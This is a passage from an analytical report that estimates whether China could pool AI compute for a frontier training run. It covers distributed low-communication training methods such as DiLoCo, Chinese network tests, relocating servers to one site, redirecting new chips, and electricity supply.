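1. Every site starts with the same weights, w₀.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, and updates its own copy after each one. Site m finishes with the weights w_m.
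3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting point, which gives the difference w₀ − w_m.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. An outer update treats the average as if it were a gradient and moves w₀ accordingly.
6. Every site replaces its weights with the result and begins the next round.

With M sites, the average and the outer update are:

Δ = [(w₀ − w₁) + (w₀ − w₂) + … + (w₀ − w_M)] / M

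v(new) = μ × v(old) + Δ

w₀(new) = w₀ − η × [Δ + μ × v(new)]

Here η is the size of the outer step, and v is a running total of earlier differences, which μ gradually shrinks. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after 100 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With η at 1 and μ at 0, the new weight is 0.92, the plain average of the two. With μ above 0, the weight moves further when the differences keep pointing the same way, and Douillard's team found that this gives much better models than plain averaging.

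The difference has as many numbers as the gradient, but the sites send it only once per round. With H at 100, the trillion-weight example needs a hundredth of the bandwidth:

1.6 × 10^13 bits / 1,000 seconds = 16 gigabits per second (Gbps)

Sending four bits per weight instead of sixteen cuts the required bandwidth to 4 Gbps. A private line of that capacity would cost 640,000 yuan a month at the price Hanso gives.

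A 16 Gbps link is fast enough only if the chips keep training while the data travels. In the original method, they stop and wait. Each exchange would then add 1,000 seconds, as long as the 100 training steps between exchanges, so the run would take twice as long.

When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, communication took up nearly a sixth of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising.

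### Successors that don't wait

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, removes most of the waiting. It divides the weights into fragments and sends a different one at each step, so that traffic flows evenly and the chips keep computing. A slow or broken site still delays the others because they all have to reach the same step.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) dropped that requirement. A central program, the syncer, holds the official copy of the weights. In the experiments, the model is split into 24 fragments, and each site sends one of them to the syncer at every step. The syncer needs an update from only one site. It then waits up to about one more step for others, merges whatever has arrived and sends the updated fragment back.

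The updated fragment reaches the sites about two steps after they sent their own versions. Each site overwrites its copy, discarding the little progress it made on that fragment in the meantime. Older asynchronous methods often applied a gradient to weights that had changed since the gradient was calculated. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this because each site calculates gradients on its current weights, and only the finished differences arrive late.

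A site that has been offline for a long time fetches the weights from a healthy site, replays the updates it missed and rejoins. It has to do this within 24 steps, so that its copy never falls far behind the others.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips, with one in the American Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, and training ran more than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronous training over the same links. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived because they made no effort to reserve bandwidth for the synchronous run. More impressively, the spread-out groups trained about as fast as eight groups in one place.

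In the other tests, benchmark scores with eight groups averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training, a gap that could easily be noise. Mixture-of-experts models also had comparable scores. With sixteen groups, the scores of a 2-billion-weight model fell slightly. Compressing the differences to four bits raised the model's loss by only 0.09%, but compressing them to two bits raised it by 32%, so going below four bits needs a better method.

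Newer variants mostly try to reduce waiting further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with approximate mixing between sites, so the sites wait less but their copies of the model differ slightly. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts synchronisation during the run, and *LACCO* (2026) overlaps communication with computation. *HeLoCo* (2026) is an asynchronous method for unequal devices and data.

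### The extra compute

Training apart for many steps has a cost that a faster network doesn't remove. The sites drift in slightly different directions, and the average is a little worse than what the same chips would have produced together. Going from one site to eight loses as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, Epoch AI estimates from published experiments. It extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. Both figures fit a simple rule:

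extra compute factor = N^0.195

For two sites the factor is 1.14, for four it is 1.31, and for a hundred it is 2.5.

This looks inconsistent with the nearly equal benchmark scores that Douillard and colleagues found with eight groups. Part of the explanation is probably that benchmarks are insensitive to small differences in loss. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a factor of 1.5 in compute changes the loss by only 2%, which a small model's scores can easily fail to show. The penalty may also shrink with scale. Douillard and colleagues found that their method improved relative to ordinary training as models and token budgets grew, although their largest scaling test had 9 billion weights.

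### Different chips at different sites

Low-communication training would remove two of the worst problems of a mixed cluster. First, chips from different makers never have to share a collective operation, because each site uses its own maker's library internally. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site copies its weights to its servers' main memory, and the syncer runs on ordinary processors, so the exchange between sites doesn't depend on the make of accelerator. Second, small rounding differences can't build up indefinitely, because every site regularly overwrites its weights with the official copy.

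Douillard and colleagues tested a mixture of chips on a 2-billion-weight model. Four groups used one generation of Google's TPU chips and four used another, and the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. They then added a further 10% of artificial variation.

| What the syncer does | Useful running time | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
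| Merges as soon as any group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Waits briefly for more groups | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the short wait, the syncer usually merged the work of one group at a time, and the model became much worse at interpreting images. When the syncer waited briefly, the groups kept working and the model was as good as the one from the run that waited for every group.

This is the clearest published test of low-communication training on mixed chips, but it was small and easy. Google designed both chips and their software, and the test used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a three-millionth of the reference run's compute. It was separate from the 12-billion-weight run across American regions. No published run is known to have combined Nvidia chips at one site with Ascends at another.

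### The Chinese tests

China's most widely reported test took place on the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), a research network that some reports call the Future Network Test Facility. It joins 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre and went into service in December 2025. According to Gizmodo, its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that computing centres linked by the network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. The centres are up to about 2,000 km apart, according to press reports.

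Liu's reported remarks about the 98% figure do not include the model, the number and type of chips, the number of sites used, or how his team measured the single centre. The figure could therefore describe a serious training run or a few steps of a small model.

In China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), Liu said that training a model with around 100 billion weights across several locations takes more than 500,000 rounds, and that each round takes about 16 seconds on CENI. That comes to about 93 days, which is a realistic length for a training run, but the figures aren't evidence that anyone completed one.

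Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data centre contractor that relays a *South China Morning Post* report, says each 16-second training round would take over 20 seconds longer without CENI. This compares CENI with the same kind of training over a worse network, so it doesn't show how much slower CENI is than a single hall.

The best-documented demonstration was a file transfer. CENI carried 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, a distance of about 1,000 km according to Tom's Hardware:

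72 × 10^12 bytes × 8 / 5,760 seconds = 10^11 bits per second, or 100 Gbps

China Daily's article says the transfer would have taken 699 days over the traditional internet. That implies a connection of about 9.5 megabits per second, slower than many home broadband lines.

A 100 Gbps link would not give 98% efficiency in ordinary synchronous training of a large model. The gradients of a 100-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, come to 1.6 × 10^12 bits and would take 16 seconds to send over that link. Liu's figure for a round is also exactly 16 seconds, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the figure is an estimate of communication time rather than a measured training step. To reach 98%, the test would have needed a much faster link, a smaller model, strong compression or less frequent exchanges, all of which are possible.

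An earlier report is even weaker evidence. In 2024 the analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on X that China was the first country to train one generative model across several data centres. Morales relayed the post in *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model* and connected it with Chinese work on mixing different GPUs. Moorhead had heard about it in a conversation around a confidential meeting, and named no model, company or chip. China was not the first to train a model across several data centres, since Google had already done that with Gemini. It could still have been the first to do so with mixed chips, but Moorhead gave too little detail to check this.

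Di-PS is better evidence of what Chinese engineers can do, because its team reports the model's size, the number of chips and a comparison with a single cluster. Its model is also larger than any that Douillard's team tested.

A Japanese network is a useful comparison for CENI. NTT Docomo Business runs eight data centres, with different GPUs at each site, as a single cluster, according to CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software. The sites are spread over more than 2,000 km and joined at 100 Gbps, and one scheduler can place work at any of them. At that speed, one exchange of gradients for a trillion-weight model would take 160 seconds. This is far too slow for synchronous training at that size, but the link would suit DiLoCo well.

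### Many small sites or a few large ones

Low-communication training could let China use the dozens of municipal centres that no one else wants. Memory is a smaller obstacle there than it might seem. Each site needs a full copy of the weights and two running averages of the same size. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, this comes to 6 terabytes, excluding working data, and would fit in 47 Ascend 910Cs. A 384-chip Huawei supernode has eight times that much memory. But many older centres lack the fast links needed between the chips that hold a copy.

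Differences in speed between sites are the larger obstacle. The syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo weights each site's contribution by the tokens it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. If one site has a tenth of another's chips and processes a tenth of the text in equally long steps, it does a tenth of the work but gets a hundredth of the weight. The smaller site could instead use full-sized batches and take a tenth as many steps, which would give it a tenth of the weight, but it would contribute to updates less often.

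Epoch AI's rule for the extra compute gives a rough idea of how many sites the reference run would need. Without any penalty the run takes 290,000 H100-equivalents. Each added site brings compute but also raises the requirement a little, so the number of sites, N, has to satisfy:

N × (H100-equivalents per site) = 290,000 × N^0.195

| H100-equivalents per site | Sites needed without the penalty | Sites needed with the penalty | Total H100-equivalents with the penalty |
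|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 4 | 375,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 9 | 440,000 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 66 | 660,000 |
| 1,000 | 290 | about 1,150 | 1.15 million |

A run on centres of 1,000 H100-equivalents would use almost two-thirds of all the AI compute in China, by Zakaria's estimate. There are also far too few sites, since Strider found only 106 Chinese-owned AI data centres in operation in May 2025. The rule comes from experiments with small models and few sites, so the last row extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Even so, small centres would become attractive only if the penalty were much smaller than Epoch AI thinks.

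A few large sites look far more practical. Horinger at its August size, DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia and Huawei's Wuhu campus as planned for the end of 2027 would together have 314,000 H100-equivalents. That would be slightly more than enough for the reference run if the owners agreed to pool their chips and the chips reached 40% utilisation. Horinger and Wuhu are about 1,200 km apart in a straight line, so the delay between them would probably be under 10 milliseconds. With only three sites, dedicated fibre for synchronous training is affordable and avoids a compute penalty of about 24%.

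Reliability is a reason to prefer low-communication methods. If each site is fully working 99% of the time, all sites are working at once 97% of the time with three sites, 82% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. Whenever a site failed, operators of a synchronous run would have to drop it and rearrange the work, or leave all the others idle.

Douillard and colleagues simulated training runs in which each chip fails about once a year. With 300,000 chips, one synchronous cluster that drops failed groups spent 80% of its time on useful work, compared with 96% for eight independent groups. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 58% and 88%. The advantage comes from splitting up the run rather than from the distance between groups, so a single large campus could use the same method.

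Recovering from a failure takes more bandwidth than normal training. A returning site has to fetch the full 6 terabytes within one cycle of steps, while the other sites keep training. If a cycle is 100 steps of 10 seconds each, this takes 48 Gbps on top of the usual 16. The extra capacity would sit unused most of the time unless the sites lent it to other users.

Douillard and colleagues also added spare groups of chips partway through a run, to imitate capacity that becomes free at night. Doubling the compute for half of the training work cut the total time to 75% of what it would otherwise have been, the full saving possible. Doing the same with ordinary synchronous training made it 2% slower, because moving the model to the new groups took so long. This is the best argument for using the less busy Chinese centres as temporary help for a run based mainly at a few big sites.

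All of this rests on training runs far smaller than the reference run:

| Run | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Size of the reference run by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 17,000 times larger |
| Largest internet runs by the end of 2025 | 8 to 40 billion | up to 6 × 10^23 | at least 1,700 times larger |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest test of a 5-billion-weight model | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 33,000 times larger |
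| Decoupled DiLoCo, mixed TPU generations | 2 billion | 3 × 10^20 | 3 million times larger |

The largest active internet network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was pretraining a 72-billion-weight model in December 2025. At that speed, the reference run would take 35 years. The volunteers and start-ups behind such networks are short of chips, so their slow speed is weak evidence of the method's limits. Epoch AI thinks that low-communication training is probably feasible at frontier scale, and that gathering the compute is the harder part. A government with several large data centres would have the compute, but nobody has yet tested whether the method still works when each site holds tens of thousands of chips.

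## Moving chips to a single site

Training across several cities takes either a lot of fibre or some extra compute. Moving the chips to one site avoids the need for either, and *AI 2027* relies on this form of pooling. Most of the time goes on getting the chips from their owners and preparing halls with enough power, cooling and network capacity, and little goes on transport. New chips need the same halls, but nobody has to unplug them first, so a government that wanted one huge site would do better to redirect deliveries than to move installed chips.

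### The load for the reference run

H100s usually come eight to a server:

290,000 / 8 ≈ 36,000 servers

A server of this kind weighs about 130 kg, or 170 kg packed, so the packed servers would weigh roughly 6,200 tonnes in total. Lorries would run out of floor space long before they reached their weight limit. At 50 packed servers per lorry, moving them would take about 725 loads, or perhaps 1,000 with switches, cables and storage. Thirty lorries a day could finish in about a month.

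Power is harder to arrange. SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters* puts the load at about 150 megawatts per 100,000 H100s before cooling, so the reference run needs about 435 megawatts. Less than half of that goes to the GPUs. Huawei's Horinger campus draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, and at that rate an Ascend site would need about 610 megawatts for the same run.

The equipment is also too expensive to leave idle. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, buildings included. A site big enough for the reference run would cost about $23 billion at the same rate. If everything lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $380 million.

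### From the old hall to the new one

Planners would first have to find and obtain the servers, including the Nvidia chips that the big internet companies are using. Smuggled chips are scattered among buyers who have strong reasons to stay off an official register. Even if each owner had 1,000 chips, the state would have to deal with 290 owners.

In 2025 Chinese firms were removing used A100s and H100s from servers and rebuilding them into systems for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. Engineers would have to inspect each rebuilt machine before relying on it in a synchronous training run.

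The chips must then be shut down, and even a short move interrupts service. In *ORD1 data center migration*, the American hosting company Rackspace warned customers of a six-hour outage while it moved their machines to another part of the same room.

A move by the video platform Bilibili is the best guide to how fast servers can be moved in China. H3C (2025), the equipment maker that managed it, reports that the project took 18 months and involved tens of thousands of servers and switches in several regions. The team worked in batches to keep the service running, and took one batch of more than 1,700 devices from removal to restart within a week. At that speed, one crew would need 21 weeks to move 36,000 servers, and five crews would need about a month.

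H3C reports a failure rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, 36 servers would fail, or about 290 chips, fewer than the reference run would lose to ordinary failures in two days. The rate could be higher for this move, because H3C is advertising its own work and web servers are simpler than GPU servers. At 2%, about 5,800 chips would fail, so the operator would want spares but would still have a usable cluster.

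The closest case for AI chips is that of the American company Meta, which emptied five working data centres on one campus and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s in them "in a matter of months" (Meta, 2025). Oladimeji (2025) reports in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* that the company redesigned its loading docks, built robots to move 1,000-pound racks and designed packaging that needed no crates. Workers quadrupled the network capacity, replaced hundreds of metres of fibre and dug trenches to join the five data centres.

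Meta's example is encouraging, but Meta owned both the buildings and the old servers it moved out to make room for the H100s. A Chinese project would have to take servers from many owners and make them work together. During Bilibili's move, H3C replaced faulty parts, updated firmware and gave every machine the same system software. Servers from 290 owners would need far more of this work.

Testing could easily take longer than moving the chips by lorry. When Meta first ran jobs on thousands of GPUs, stragglers and failures kept interrupting them. The company and its partners eventually cut interruptions about fiftyfold. A newly assembled cluster of 290,000 second-hand chips would probably start with an interruption rate closer to Meta's early one than its later one.

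### How long the halls take

Judging by Meta and Bilibili, the relocation might take four to six months if suitable data halls are already empty. If they aren't, the timeline would depend mainly on how long construction takes.

Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building started operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the campus's buildings have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to near-full operation. Epoch AI allows three months at the end for installing servers. The five buildings it expects to be running by early 2028 average 28,000 H100-equivalents each, so the reference run would fill about ten buildings of that size. It would fill eleven the size of Meta's halls, which averaged 26,000 H100s.

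ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* reports Huawei's claim that it can build its data centre at Wuhu in about nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 24. More than 90% of the electrical and mechanical systems can arrive preassembled, which cuts their delivery time from six months to three. However, Epoch AI estimates that a building at Wuhu takes 550 days (about 18 months) to become fully operational. The nine months may cover only the construction work.

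A campus big enough to house the chips may already exist. The energy company Envision opened one at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, in August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) gives it a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and room for a million GPUs, though these figures are for what the campus could hold rather than what it held at opening. DeepSeek reportedly wants a gigawatt of capacity in the same city, and more than a dozen other firms have projects there. A "single site" could therefore be a city with many operators' halls a few kilometres apart. Similarly, Meta is building its next cluster, Prometheus, in several ordinary data centres, some weatherproof tents and rented halls nearby.

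### Servers that travel well, and supernodes that do not

An eight-chip air-cooled server is the easiest machine to move. The fast links between its chips are all inside the box, so it needs only a rack, power and network cables at the new site. By SemiAnalysis's figures, four such servers in a rack draw about 41 kilowatts.

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Intermediaries allegedly set up servers in South-East Asian data centres, waited for the inspection, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to Nvidia's 72-chip racks because they are smaller.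 Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters". If the report is right, several thousand Blackwells still worked after their servers were taken apart, shipped across a border and rebuilt. Most other smuggled chips probably travelled as new goods, which is less demanding than moving installed servers.

Liquid-cooled racks are harder to install in older halls. Meta's version of the 72-chip Blackwell system takes two racks and draws about 140 kilowatts. Meta's older halls have no liquid cooling, so it had to put four cooling racks beside each pair, which brought each system to six racks.

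Huawei's supernodes are even harder to move. A CloudMatrix 384 works as one machine only after technicians reconnect its 16 racks. Moving the roughly 1,000 supernodes needed for the reference run would involve 16,000 racks and 6.9 million optical modules. If 0.1% of the modules failed after the move, technicians would need to find and replace about seven in every supernode. A full Atlas 950 fills ten times as many cabinets, so operators will want to leave it where it was first installed.

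This is a problem for a national project, because Huawei's supernodes hold many of the best domestic training chips. The state could take over a whole hall of supernodes and use it as one site in a distributed run, which would be much cheaper than moving them.

### Old chips that repay moving poorly

A server with slow chips takes up about as much lorry space as one with fast chips. The table uses Zakaria's count of China's AI chips and assumes eight chips per server and 50 servers per lorry.

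| Chip | Servers per 10,000 H100-equivalents | Lorry loads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,250 | 25 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,630 | 33 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 3,710 | 74 |
| Nvidia A100 | 3,950 | 79 |
| Nvidia H20 | 8,340 | 167 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 9,620 | 192 |

All the H20s in China would fill about 187,000 servers. Moving them by lorry would be affordable, but every server would also need rack space, a network connection and somebody to install it. It makes more sense to leave the H20s where they are, running models for users.

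### Chips that have already changed hands

China has an active second-hand market for AI chips. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported that some AI data centres with too few customers were dismantling their machines, refurbishing the graphics cards and selling them as new. Selling the cards brought in several times the profit of renting them out, and renting would have taken three to five years to recoup the investment. The reports of resale don't identify the provinces the chips left or reached. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese authority moving working AI accelerators from one province to another.

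The evidence is better for plans to send new chips to chosen places. In 2025 officials in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres that were to use 115,000 H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, was to get about 80,500 of them, over a quarter of what the reference run needs. American rules barred those chips from China at the time, so the approvals are weak evidence that the chips arrived.

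Huawei is now deploying a cluster of 256,000 accelerators, according to iXBT's *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска*. If these are Ascend 950DTs, each equal to about half an H100, the cluster would equal about 131,000 H100s. The cluster and DeepSeek's order for 160,000 would together need more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so at least one of the two would have to wait for chips made after 2026.

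### What redirecting new chips can achieve

A short formula can check whether sending 80% of new chips to Tianwan from mid-2026 would give the site 40% of the national stock by February 2027, as in *AI 2027*. Suppose the stock starts at S and grows by a factor G. The new chips are then (G − 1) × S, and the site gets 80% of them. If the site starts empty and no chips retire:

site's share = 0.8 × (G − 1) × S / (G × S) = 0.8 × (1 − 1/G)

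For the site to hold 40% of China's compute, the country's total has to double. Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on this, writing that China's compute has doubled since early 2026. But the site gets 80% of new chips only from the middle of the year, so chips that arrived earlier shouldn't count. Dean puts growth in the world's stock at 2.25 times a year, with China's share about constant. At that rate, the site would hold 33% of China's compute after eight months and 44% after twelve.

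In the story, 2 million H100-equivalents are 40% of the national stock, which implies a total of 5 million. The missing seven percentage points are therefore about 330,000 H100-equivalents. To meet the story's date, China would need to relocate more installed compute than the whole reference run uses, or start redirecting chips about two months earlier.

Compute in China may grow more slowly than in the story. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress's forecast of 8.8 million H100-equivalents for 2027 includes 2.8 million rented in foreign clouds. That leaves 6 million in China, up from 3.6 million now.

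| Source of the growth rate | Growth in a year | Share after 8 months | Share after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total, year to June 2026 | 2.77 | 39% | 51% |
| World growth in *AI 2027* | 2.25 | 33% | 44% |
| Official total, first half of 2026, annualised | 1.89 | 28% | 38% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 to 2027 | 1.67 | 23% | 32% |
| A round figure for the independent estimates | 1.6 | 22% | 30% |
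| Zakaria's stock plus Huawei's 2026 output | 1.49 | 19% | 26% |

Only the official growth rate for the year to June 2026 supports 40% after eight months, and the official total may include halls that are not yet full. The last row is too low because it includes only Huawei. Roughly 22% to 28% after eight months looks most likely, and about a third after a year.

The Institute for Progress forecasts that 2.4 million H100-equivalents will arrive in China in 2027. A site that got 80% of them would have 1.9 million by December. It would be almost as large as the site in the story, but ten months later. Limits on memory supply could delay it further.

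The reference frontier run would use about 8% of the 3.6 million AI chips now in China, and Horinger has about 2%.

The state is also unlikely to be able to direct 80% of all new chips, because buyers of smuggled chips won't volunteer them. Huawei's output is easier to direct. Excluding the 950PRs, which suit inference, this year's Ascend chips come to about 490,000 H100-equivalents. A site receiving 80% of those would reach 290,000 in about nine months. If the chips reached only 30% utilisation, the site would need 386,000, which would take about a year. By then builders could have finished halls designed for those chips. No one would have lost a working service, and the site would have only two types of accelerator, both from Huawei.

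The story's later numbers also follow from its growth rate. Later in 2027, after the government has directed nearly all new chips to the site, Kokotajlo and colleagues give it 60% of China's compute, or 5 million H100-equivalents. A site that starts with 40% and receives all new chips reaches 60% once China's total compute has grown by half, which takes six months if compute grows 2.25-fold a year.

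### What one site costs

Moving installed chips stops the work they were doing. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president, said it is "extremely expensive to take down data centers that are in production". If each server is off for a week, as in Bilibili's batch, the project loses about 7% of the work in a 100-day run. If the servers wait three months for an unfinished hall, it loses 90%. The services that ran on the chips lose that capacity permanently unless the owners get replacements, and the project exists because chips are scarce.

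Putting all the chips at one site also means that a fire, a sabotaged substation or a missile could stop the whole run. A run split into independent groups at several sites could continue with the groups that were left. Secrecy offers little protection, because satellites can see a campus of this size. Keeping recent copies of the weights elsewhere would save the model but not the chips. However, a single campus is easier to guard against spies than twenty.

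Finally, a site that takes whatever chips arrive becomes a mixed cluster. Chinese buyers received 2.008 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in iXBT's *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia supplied 34% of them, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. A site that took 80% of those deliveries would have received about 540,000 chips from Nvidia, 460,000 from Huawei and 600,000 from other suppliers.

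Planners can avoid most of this by sorting chips before delivery. They could send the 600,000 chips to ordinary data centres to serve users, and put Nvidia and Huawei chips in separate halls. Each group could then train a separate model, or the two could share one training run over a few kilometres of fibre.

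## Electricity supply as a reason to choose a site

If it used power at the same rate as Huawei's Horinger campus, a single Ascend site for the reference run would need about 610 megawatts. China can easily supply that much, and its cheapest power is in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei and several AI companies already use data centres. Low prices there roughly offset the cost of the extra electricity Huawei's chips use. Electricity is only about 5% of such a site's yearly cost, though, so low prices are a good reason to choose one site over another but do little to relieve a shortage of chips.

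### What counts as a surplus

People use "surplus" to mean spare generating capacity, new capacity added each year, or wind and solar power that the grid turns away.

Spare capacity is the extra power that stations could still produce when demand is highest. China's demand reached a record 1,560 gigawatts (GW) on 7 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's peak power load hits another summer record* (2026). The country had 4,040 GW of generating capacity at the end of June, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). Nearly half of that was wind and solar, which may produce little at the hour of peak demand. The remaining 2,090 GW exceeds the peak by about 530 GW.

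The usable margin is smaller because some plants are always under repair and dams run low in dry months. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, estimates in Global Times' *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity* (2026) that about 20% of coal plant capacity is spare. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) counts 1,263 GW of coal plants, so about 250 GW would be spare, which is still 400 times what the reference run needs.

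China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, and its total capacity grew 16.1% to 3,890 GW, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 GW of capacity that year, and developers there plan to add 86 GW in 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of that planned capacity, leaving about 6 GW for all other sources. China opened 30 GW of coal plants in the first half of 2026 alone and retired 2.7 GW.

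China's solar additions are slowing, however. The country installed about 124 GW in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), compared with 253 GW in the same months of 2025.

Curtailment means turning down wind and solar farms when the grid can't take their output. Qin and Shearer estimate that China curtailed 360 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the first half of 2026, or 26.1% of what the farms could have produced. The government's rates are much lower, at 8.6% for solar and 9.1% for wind, according to Adevărul's *China nu a putut folosi o cantitate de energie solară* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Wind and solar supplied about 1,250 TWh in those months, so curtailment at the official rates would be roughly 120 TWh.

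Qin and Shearer use weather data to detect unreported curtailment. They work for organisations that promote clean energy, but the government made its own figures harder to check in March, when it stopped publishing monthly curtailment by province. The choice between the two estimates hardly matters here, because a 100-day reference run on Ascends would use about 1.5 TWh, little more than 1% of the lower one.

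| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 4,195 TWh |
| Record peak demand | 1,560 GW (August 2026) | 759 GW (July 2025) |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Capacity added in 2026 | about 270 GW by October | 86 GW planned for the year |
| Wind and solar curtailed, first half of 2026 | 120 to 360 TWh | no single national figure |

S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) and CNA's *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) give the consumption figures. EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025) gives the American peak. The Chinese additions for 2026 are calculated from the 4,160 GW of installed capacity that WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) gives for the end of October. The comparison of additions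 somewhat favors China, because its total includes small rooftop panels while the American total covers only large plants.

AI is a small load on China's power system. The country's internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Record electricity demand in China reflects strong economic momentum* (2026). That was about 1% of national consumption, though up 44% in a year. If all 3.6 million H100-equivalents thought to be in China were as efficient as Horinger's, they would draw about 7.6 GW, or half a percent of the August peak.

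### Why a surplus is not yet power at a site

Most of the unused power is far from the coast. Qin and Shearer put curtailment over the past year at 15% to 30% in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, and below 3% in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui. China has too few long-distance lines to carry the power east (The Straits Times, *China’s coal power lock-in a sign of green growing pains*, 2026). Flow between provinces and regions peaked at 278 GW in July, less than a fifth of national demand at the time.

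A computing project can avoid this problem by locating near where the power is generated, because fibre is much cheaper to build than a high-voltage line. The surplus should also last long enough to justify the move. Yuan Ren, an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, told Reuters that the pressure from curtailment would continue throughout this decade.

The site then needs a substation to bring high-voltage power down to a level the halls can use. The 220-kilovolt substation for the first phase of Envision's campus at Ulanqab costs 60 million yuan (about $9 million), according to an environmental filing from December 2025. That is a tiny fraction of the price of the chips, but servers that arrive before the substation is ready sit unused.

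Night is a harder problem. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, a 360-megawatt wind and solar project supplies a computing cluster through its own line, without using the public grid. Global Times reports that it can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year:

700,000 megawatt-hours / 8,760 hours = 80 megawatts on average

A similar project in Ulanqab has 300 megawatts of wind and solar and 45 megawatts of storage, and should supply 848 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 97 megawatts on average. Each megawatt of steady load therefore needs 3 to 4.5 megawatts of wind and solar, so the reference run would need 1.9 to 2.7 gigawatts.

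High average wind and solar output doesn't guarantee power on a still night. By the end of 2025, Ulanqab had 11 gigawatt-hours of storage, enough to run a 610-megawatt site for about 18 hours if nobody else used it. That would last through a night but not a week without wind. Running only on surplus wind or solar power would avoid the need for storage, but it would leave very expensive chips idle for most of the day.

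The public grid has to fill the gaps, largely with coal. The five provinces with the most curtailment opened about 57 GW of coal plants between 2022 and mid-2026. The rules that protect those plants also cause some of the curtailment. Coal generators must sign annual contracts for 70% of the previous year's output, or as little as 60% in some provinces. A coal unit can only reduce its output so far before it has to shut down, and restarting is expensive. So coal plants often keep running through windy and sunny hours while wind and solar farms cut their output. A data centre benefits from coal power at night, but it also pays for a system that wastes some of the cheapest electricity.

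Another rule limits how much coal power a site may use. New data centres in the national hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, according to *中國AI新王牌！全球最大AI數據中心內蒙古啟動 建構體系化競爭力*, a reposted commentary on HK01. If officials measure this share over a whole year, a site could still use coal power on windless nights. The state could also exempt a national project from the rule.

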